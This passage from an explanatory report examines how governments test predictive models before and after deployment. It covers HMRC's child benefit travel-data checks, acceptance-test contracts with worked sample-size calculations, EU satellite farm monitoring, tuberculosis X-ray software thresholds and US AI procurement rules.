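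The team used this to plan how to spend an aid budget. The government withholds aid from neighbourhoods estimated with confidence to be above the line, pays those estimated with confidence to be below it, and sends surveyors to the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, with a model trained only on data from other countries, this plan delivered more aid per eligible recipient than paying everyone or surveying everyone first.

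The size of the advantage depends on the assumed budget. The simulated budget equalled the cost of surveying every neighbourhood in the country, so a full survey would leave nothing to distribute. If the budget were ten times as large, a full survey would use only a tenth of it, and a map could save a much smaller share.

The 5% limit holds only if the surveyed neighbourhoods used for calibration resemble those the decisions will affect. It is also an average, so a remote district or a minority group could face a higher rate of wrong exclusions. The team advises governments to budget for a small, recent survey in each place where they use the method. That may be difficult, because the surveys behind both African studies depended on aid money that the US government has since cut.

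### Travel records and child benefit in Britain

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used data matching to look for people who had left the country but still received child benefit. The Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger data, and a fixed rule, not a learned model, flagged anyone who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Each match was still a prediction about where somebody lived, and HMRC had no register of correct answers, partly because Britain does not collect border-control data when people leave.

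Of the three cases, this one had the most thorough test before launch. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a pilot that ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. HMRC knew that the travel data were unreliable because they record planned journeys, including trips that people cancelled. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff therefore searched the payroll tax system for signs that claimants were still working in Britain, and removed those who were. HMRC stopped payments to the others and asked for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks.

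The process changed before the full launch in August 2025. The experienced staff were not yet available, so HMRC used temporary workers instead. It considered the employment check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data covered five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the launch. HMRC also sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

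HMRC opened 23,794 cases and stopped payments in all of them. People who had cancelled a holiday lost their benefit, as did people who had flown out and returned by ferry or train. Some residents of Northern Ireland had come home through Ireland, across a land border that the data do not cover. HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October and ran a simpler version of the employment check on those already open. The National Audit Office later compared the outcomes:

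| | Pilot | First rollout (as of April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, none of the 527 people removed by the employment check lost a payment. In the rollout, HMRC stopped payments to at least 14,156 people whom it later either cleared because of their jobs (5,327) or confirmed as eligible (8,829).

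The data-sharing board that approved the rollout had seen the pilot's results, but HMRC did not tell the board about the new process, and no rule required HMRC to do so. The results described a procedure that HMRC no longer used.

### Why the error rate kept changing

The published error rate depended on when somebody calculated it, because HMRC closed eligible cases much sooner than ineligible ones. An eligible claimant could settle a case with a phone call or a payroll record, whereas HMRC usually confirmed ineligibility only after deadlines had passed. By the end of December, it had completed 93% of the cases that it eventually confirmed as eligible and 10% of those it confirmed as ineligible. Applying these percentages to the April totals gives the following picture:

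| Date | Eligible cases closed | Ineligible cases closed | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | about 13,200 | about 900 | 6% |
| End of February 2026 | 13,200 to 14,200 | about 7,700 | 35% to 37% |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 39% |

Judging by closed cases alone, 94% of the matches appeared wrong in December and 61% four months later, although the matches had not changed. Dividing by all 23,794 cases avoids this exaggeration but treats open cases as if none were ineligible.

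Of the 628 open cases, 507 involved people who had asked HMRC to reconsider after it found them ineligible. Counting them as ineligible would raise the 38% figure to 40%, while further successful appeals could lower it. HMRC's estimate that the rollout saved £60 million assumes about 9,500 ineligible claims, roughly the number confirmed plus those 507.

The results also depend on which cases are counted. The pilot's result was 61% of the people HMRC contacted, or 54% if the people removed by the employment check are included. The rollout's 38% includes those people. Without them it would be 49%, so the rollout did worse than the pilot either way, by 12 or 16 points.

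HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made it easier to prove eligibility, but the longer travel period could also have produced weaker matches. The evidence can't separate the two explanations, because HMRC changed the matches and the reference labels at the same time.

The labels could be wrong in both directions. Some people may have kept the benefit after a phone call even though they had moved abroad. HMRC also ended payments to anyone who never replied, so the group labelled ineligible may include people who live in Britain but missed the letter or gave up on the form.

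In March 2026, HMRC restarted the scheme with 50 new cases a week. It now checks employment first, includes ferry and rail journeys, and gives people a month to reply before it stops any payment. The last change reduces the harm from each wrong match even if the matches are no more accurate.

HMRC still bases its five-year savings forecast of £366 million on the pilot and planned to revise the forecast for the autumn budget. It can't say how long eligible families went without payments on average, or how many received the 14-page letter. The National Audit Office did not assess the quality of the Home Office's travel data.

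HMRC also investigated only people whom the data had flagged, so its figures measure precision but, because of verification bias, cannot reliably measure recall. The pilot began with a random sample of claimants, so HMRC could have estimated recall by also checking a few hundred of the roughly 196,000 people in that sample whom the travel records did not flag.

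## Acceptance tests agreed between vendor and buyer

HMRC ran a careful pilot of its child benefit checks and then launched a different procedure. Kenya's Social Health Authority received a critical review of its income formula days before launching it. Either launch might have gone differently if the people involved had decided beforehand which results would stop it.

In an acceptance test, vendor and buyer agree by contract how they will check the system and what result it must reach before anyone collects reference labels. Neither side needs ground truth when it signs. They agree on the measure first because each side will later prefer the one that suits it. The sesame model in the earlier example had an overall accuracy of 97.4% and a precision of 40%, and after the fact a vendor would quote the accuracy and a ministry the precision.

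### What the contract has to settle

A contract for a map of a fairly common crop might contain these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | All land in the deployment region in the coming season, including remote districts |
| Measure | Precision, with a separate minimum for recall |
| Minimum level | A model with 80% precision should fail and one with 90% should pass |
| Sample | The national statistics office draws it at random, after the vendor has delivered the map |
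| Labels | An agronomy institute visits the plots without seeing the map |
| Secrecy | The vendor learns the locations and labels only after scoring |
| Failure | The vendor may correct the model once and face a new sample; a second failure ends the contract |
| Retesting | Every season, and before any new version goes into use |

An acceptance test needs to measure recall as well as precision, because a vendor can raise precision by flagging fewer cases. If the sesame model flagged only five unmistakable plots, its precision would be 100% and its recall 25%. Checking recall requires field teams to visit unflagged land too. Giving them a mixture of flagged and unflagged plots also helps keep their labels unbiased, because they cannot guess what the map shows.

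For a finished map, the simplest protection against cheating is for the vendor to hand over every prediction before anyone draws the test sample. Keeping the sample secret matters more for a system that continually makes predictions for new cases, such as an income model, because a vendor that knew the test households could give them special treatment.

The parties also have to agree on definitions, such as whether fallow land counts as cropland, and on who will settle doubtful labels before anyone compares the labels with the predictions. For maps, a contract could name the protocol that Tyukavina and colleagues edited as the standard for sampling and analysis.

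### The buyer's risk and the vendor's risk

When an acceptance test uses a sample, the buyer may accept a bad model by chance, or the vendor may lose a sale because a good model failed by chance. The parties can choose how large each risk should be.

Let p₀ be a precision that the buyer wants to reject and p₁ one that it wants to accept. The usual approximation for the number of flagged cases is

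n = [z_a √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_b √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

For a 5% chance of accepting the worse model and a 10% chance of rejecting the better one, z_a is 1.645 and z_b is 1.282. With p₀ = 80% and p₁ = 90%, the formula gives (0.658 + 0.384)² / 0.01, or about 109 flagged cases. The model passes if it is right on at least 95 of them.

The formula treats counts as if they were continuous, so the real risks differ slightly. Exact binomial probabilities for 95 out of 109 are 3.5% for accepting the worse model and 12.7% for rejecting the better one. The smallest sample that keeps both promises is 112 cases with at least 97 right, which gives risks of 4.7% and 9.2%. The test treats other models as follows:

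| Model's true precision | Chance of passing (at least 97 right out of 112) |
|---|---|
| 75% | under 1% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 85% | 38% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 95% | over 99% |

A model with 85% precision usually fails the test, although it is better than the 80% model the buyer set out to reject. A buyer who would be content with 85% should choose different precision levels for the test. Distinguishing 85% from 90% with the same risks of error takes about 380 cases. A test of only 20 cases that requires 18 correct would accept the 80% model 21% of the time and reject the 90% model 32% of the time.

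These figures assume perfect labels, and label errors mostly hurt the vendor. If the field teams label 95% of plots correctly and their mistakes are independent of the model's, a model with 90% precision would match the labels on only 86% of flagged plots and would fail the test about half the time. The contract therefore needs to require better labels or set a minimum that allows for the labels' measured error rate.

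The calculation also assumes that the plots are scattered. If instead there are ten flagged plots in each village and errors in the same village have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect of 1.9 raises the number of visits from 112 to about 213.

### Whether the test is worth its cost

The cost of a test is easy to estimate, and the buyer can compare it with the cost of wrong decisions. DNA tests of cassava in Malawi added about $25 per household. Suppose a visit costs another $50, so testing 112 plots would cost $8,400. If the ministry pays a $100 subsidy for each of 10,000 flagged plots, it would make 1,000 more wrong payments each season, worth $100,000, using a model with 80% precision than using one with 90%.

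The test catches the worse model about 95% of the time. If the ministry could then buy the better model at once, the test would pay for itself if there was at least a 9% chance that the vendor's model was the worse one. If rejecting any model, good or bad, also cost $30,000 in delay, that chance would have to be at least about 16%. With only 500 flagged plots, the worse model would cause $5,000 in extra wrong payments, which is less than the price of the test.

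This calculation covers only the ministry's budget. When HMRC wrongly stopped child benefit payments, much of the cost fell on the families. A welfare office that counts only its own money will probably test too little.

### The yearly check on satellite monitoring of EU farms

The EU pays farmers for land that meets certain conditions, and its member states use satellites to check those conditions. A European Commission document on the method describes using machine learning to recognise crops in images from the Sentinel satellites. According to Agence Europe's *Positive report from European Commission on delivery model for 2023-2027 CAP*, the monitoring now operates across the EU and lets countries verify conditions without on-the-spot checks.

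The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022) requires each country to assess the quality of its own monitoring every year. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026), revised the procedure from 1 January 2026. It now works like this:

1. The country takes a representative sample of parcels. The sample has to include every type of payment with at least one condition that the monitoring system can check.
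2. Assessors look at images from the same calendar year that show the actual situation on the ground conclusively, or visit the parcel when they need to. If the monitoring system relied on farmers' geotagged photos, people may examine those photos instead of an algorithm.
3. The country calculates how many hectares received a wrong decision. It also counts the parcels that the system found in breach and the parcels that really were in breach after the last date for farmers to amend their applications.
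4. If the results reveal deficiencies, the country proposes remedies, and may have to add details about them to the next year's report.

The figure in hectares is more informative than the two counts, which can match even if they refer to different parcels. Under the rules, the countries must also measure declared areas on the same sample of parcels. According to the 2022 regulation, a parcel may have both a wrong area and a wrong decision, so adding results from separate samples could overestimate the effect on the reported totals.

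This assessment has two gaps as an acceptance test. The country that runs the system also draws and labels the sample, although the Commission supplies technical guidance and wants results that are comparable between countries. The articles on the assessment also set no maximum error, so a country has to explain and correct deficiencies but cannot fail as a vendor can. Those articles do not require countries to publish the error rates that would let farmers and outsiders judge the system. The system's spread across the EU is not evidence of how often it is right.

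The 2026 amendment also narrowed the assessment to conditions that the monitoring can check. In the explanatory memorandum, the European Commission says it did this to reduce farm visits and work for farmers and administrations. Six people and organisations commented on the draft, two of them farmers' associations, and most welcomed the change. The narrower scope is reasonable for testing the satellite system, but the result no longer covers errors on the other conditions, for which the Commission relies on the countries' ordinary controls.

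### Setting a local threshold for reading chest X-rays

Software for finding tuberculosis gives each chest X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100, and the health programme sets the threshold score at which patients get a laboratory sputum test. A lower threshold finds more patients but uses more tests. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends the software for people aged 15 and over, but its reviewers found that accuracy at the same threshold varied substantially between settings. People with HIV, for example, tend to have less visible lung damage from tuberculosis.

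*Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (WHO, 2021) is a toolkit for choosing a threshold that suits a tuberculosis programme's own patients. ("Calibration" here means setting the threshold, not checking the model's confidence.) In the main design, everyone who would normally be eligible for screening has an X-ray and a laboratory test, whatever score the software gives. This avoids the verification bias that comes from testing only people with high scores. An online tool then calculates the sensitivity (recall), specificity and cost per patient found at every possible threshold.

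The number of people a programme must test depends on how common the disease is. To measure a sensitivity of about 70% to within 5 points, it needs 323 people with tuberculosis, or 1,615 participants in a clinic where 20% of those tested have the disease. At the toolkit's price of $13 per test, the tests would cost about $21,000, on top of roughly $1,000 for ethics approval and the salary of a study manager. In another of the toolkit's examples, two sites that each process ten tests a day take four months to test 1,600 people.

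Screening the general public is far more expensive. If 300 people in 100,000 have tuberculosis and the software finds about half of them, the toolkit's example requires 128,000 participants. Their tests alone would cost about $1.7 million.

The toolkit therefore offers a cheaper design that takes known patients from existing records and adds a similar number of people without the disease, 646 people in all for a sensitivity of 70%. But patients who went to a clinic because they felt ill are usually easier to recognise on an X-ray than those whom screening would find, so the software could perform better in the study than it would in a community screening van. For this reason, the toolkit rules out clinic records for studies of community screening.

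The toolkit assumes that a programme has already decided to use the software, so it covers setting a threshold but not deciding whether to accept the software. A buyer could turn the same study into an acceptance test by setting a minimum performance in advance. The toolkit also suggests that countries without the software start collecting X-rays and laboratory results now and run the software on them later. A buyer could then test competing products on the same people while withholding the laboratory results from the vendors.

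Published figures show how much a new version can change the meaning of a score. The Stop TB Partnership, an alliance of organisations working on the disease, gives preliminary results for versions 6 and 7 of a product called CAD4TB, measured against Xpert, a rapid molecular test:

| Threshold | Version 6: patients found | Version 6: Xpert tests saved | Version 7: patients found | Version 7: Xpert tests saved |
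|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 30% | 90% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 43% | 88% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 55% | 85% | 59% |

Version 7 is the better product. At a threshold of 60 it saves as many tests as version 6 did at 70, and finds 88% of patients instead of 80%. But a programme that upgraded and left its threshold at 50 would miss 10% of patients instead of 3%. If a contract had required the software to find at least 90% of patients and save at least half of the tests, version 7 would have passed at a threshold of 50, while version 6 would have failed at all three thresholds.

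A local study can pay for itself. Version 7 at a threshold of 50 finds nearly as many patients as version 6 at a threshold of 60 (90% against 92%) and saves nine more tests per 100 people. At $13 per test, screening 100,000 people would save 9,000 more tests, or $117,000.

Many programmes will still find the full study too demanding. The Stop TB Partnership lists it as one of four strategies, the simplest of which is "set and forget". Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, developed a more practical approach for a project that began using version 7 in Tondo, Manila, in November 2022. They assessed whether the approach was feasible and acceptable there, which does not show whether it finds as good a threshold as the full study would.

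### Testing again

A model that passes once can get worse when the crops, the applicants or the software change. WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the X-ray software with human readers and laboratory results after setting the first threshold. The EU assessment runs every year. A contract should also require a new test when the vendor changes the model or the buyer changes the procedure around it, as HMRC did when it moved the employment check.

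Repeating a test also gives a good model more chances to fail. A model with a steady 90% precision has a 9.2% chance of failing the 112-case test each season, or a 38% chance of failing at least once in five seasons. If a single failure ended the contract, the ministry would probably lose some good suppliers. Unlimited attempts, however, make a weak model more likely to pass. A model with 80% precision that takes five tests, each on a fresh sample, has a 21% chance of passing at least one.

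One compromise is to run a full test before the purchase and a smaller one each season to detect only serious failures. Suppose the ministry visits 40 random flagged plots a year and investigates if fewer than 30 were flagged correctly. A model with 90% precision would trigger an investigation less than 1% of the time, while one that had fallen to 60% would trigger it about 96% of the time. The small test would often miss a fall to 80%, but three years of visits would give 120 cases, enough for another full test of average precision over that period.

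Every test needs a fresh sample, because a vendor that has seen the old labels may have trained on them. Between field tests, the buyer can run a label-free check, such as the suitability filter from Pouget and colleagues, and bring the next field test forward if the filter stops returning "suitable". A "suitable" result would not justify skipping the field test, because the filter can miss concept shift.

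### Procurement rules in the United States

US federal agencies now have to write parts of an acceptance test into their contracts. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and renewals of older contracts. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products that include AI, such as word processors.

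Contracts must let agencies monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. Agencies must use test data they have defined themselves. The data should be inaccessible to the vendor and resemble the data the system will encounter in use. Agencies can let the vendor run the tests, but must then oversee them closely and, if practicable, require enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. The memo also encourages agencies to require new versions to meet a performance standard before release, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short.

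A companion memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to test an AI system before deployment if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document this and other safeguards, and must stop using systems that do not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

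The first memo calls for keeping test data from the vendor, but the second allows an agency without access to the model to send its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. An agency can largely reconcile the two by sending only the inputs, mixed in with ordinary cases, and keeping the labels. It should then treat that set as used.

Neither memo sets a sample size, a minimum accuracy or a standard for the labels, so an agency could follow both and still accept a model after testing it on 20 cases. The rules give agencies the right to test, but each contract has to set these requirements.

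### What vendors can object to

If field teams mislabel 5% of plots, a vendor's chance of passing can fall from 91% to about 50%. The vendor can therefore fairly ask for a second expert visit to a random subset of plots, including some where the map and the first label agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would favour the vendor, because it could remove label errors that count against the model but not those that count in its favour.

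The vendor may also object that the buyer's data were worse than expected, perhaps because clouds hid the fields for half the season. If such seasons are normal in the region, the test should include them. The vendor can still ask to return "no answer" for cloudy plots, provided the contract sets a minimum share of plots that the map must classify. Without that minimum, a vendor could pass by classifying only the easy plots.

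Vendors may also want to keep the results private, since a failed test could lose them other customers. The OMB procurement memo prohibits contracts from stopping an agency sharing the vendor's test methods and results internally, but it does not require the agency to publish them. If the results stay unpublished, the next buyer, perhaps a ministry with even fewer records, would have to pay for its own survey to learn the same thing.

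A retest is the fairest way to handle bad luck, but it raises the buyer's risk of accepting a poor model. If a vendor that fails the 112-case test may take it again on a new sample, a model with 90% precision has less than a 1% chance of failing both times. But a model with 80% precision has a 9% chance of passing one of the tests, almost double the risk that the buyer agreed to. To keep that risk at 5% overall, each test has to limit it to about 2.5%, which requires more visits or a higher pass mark.
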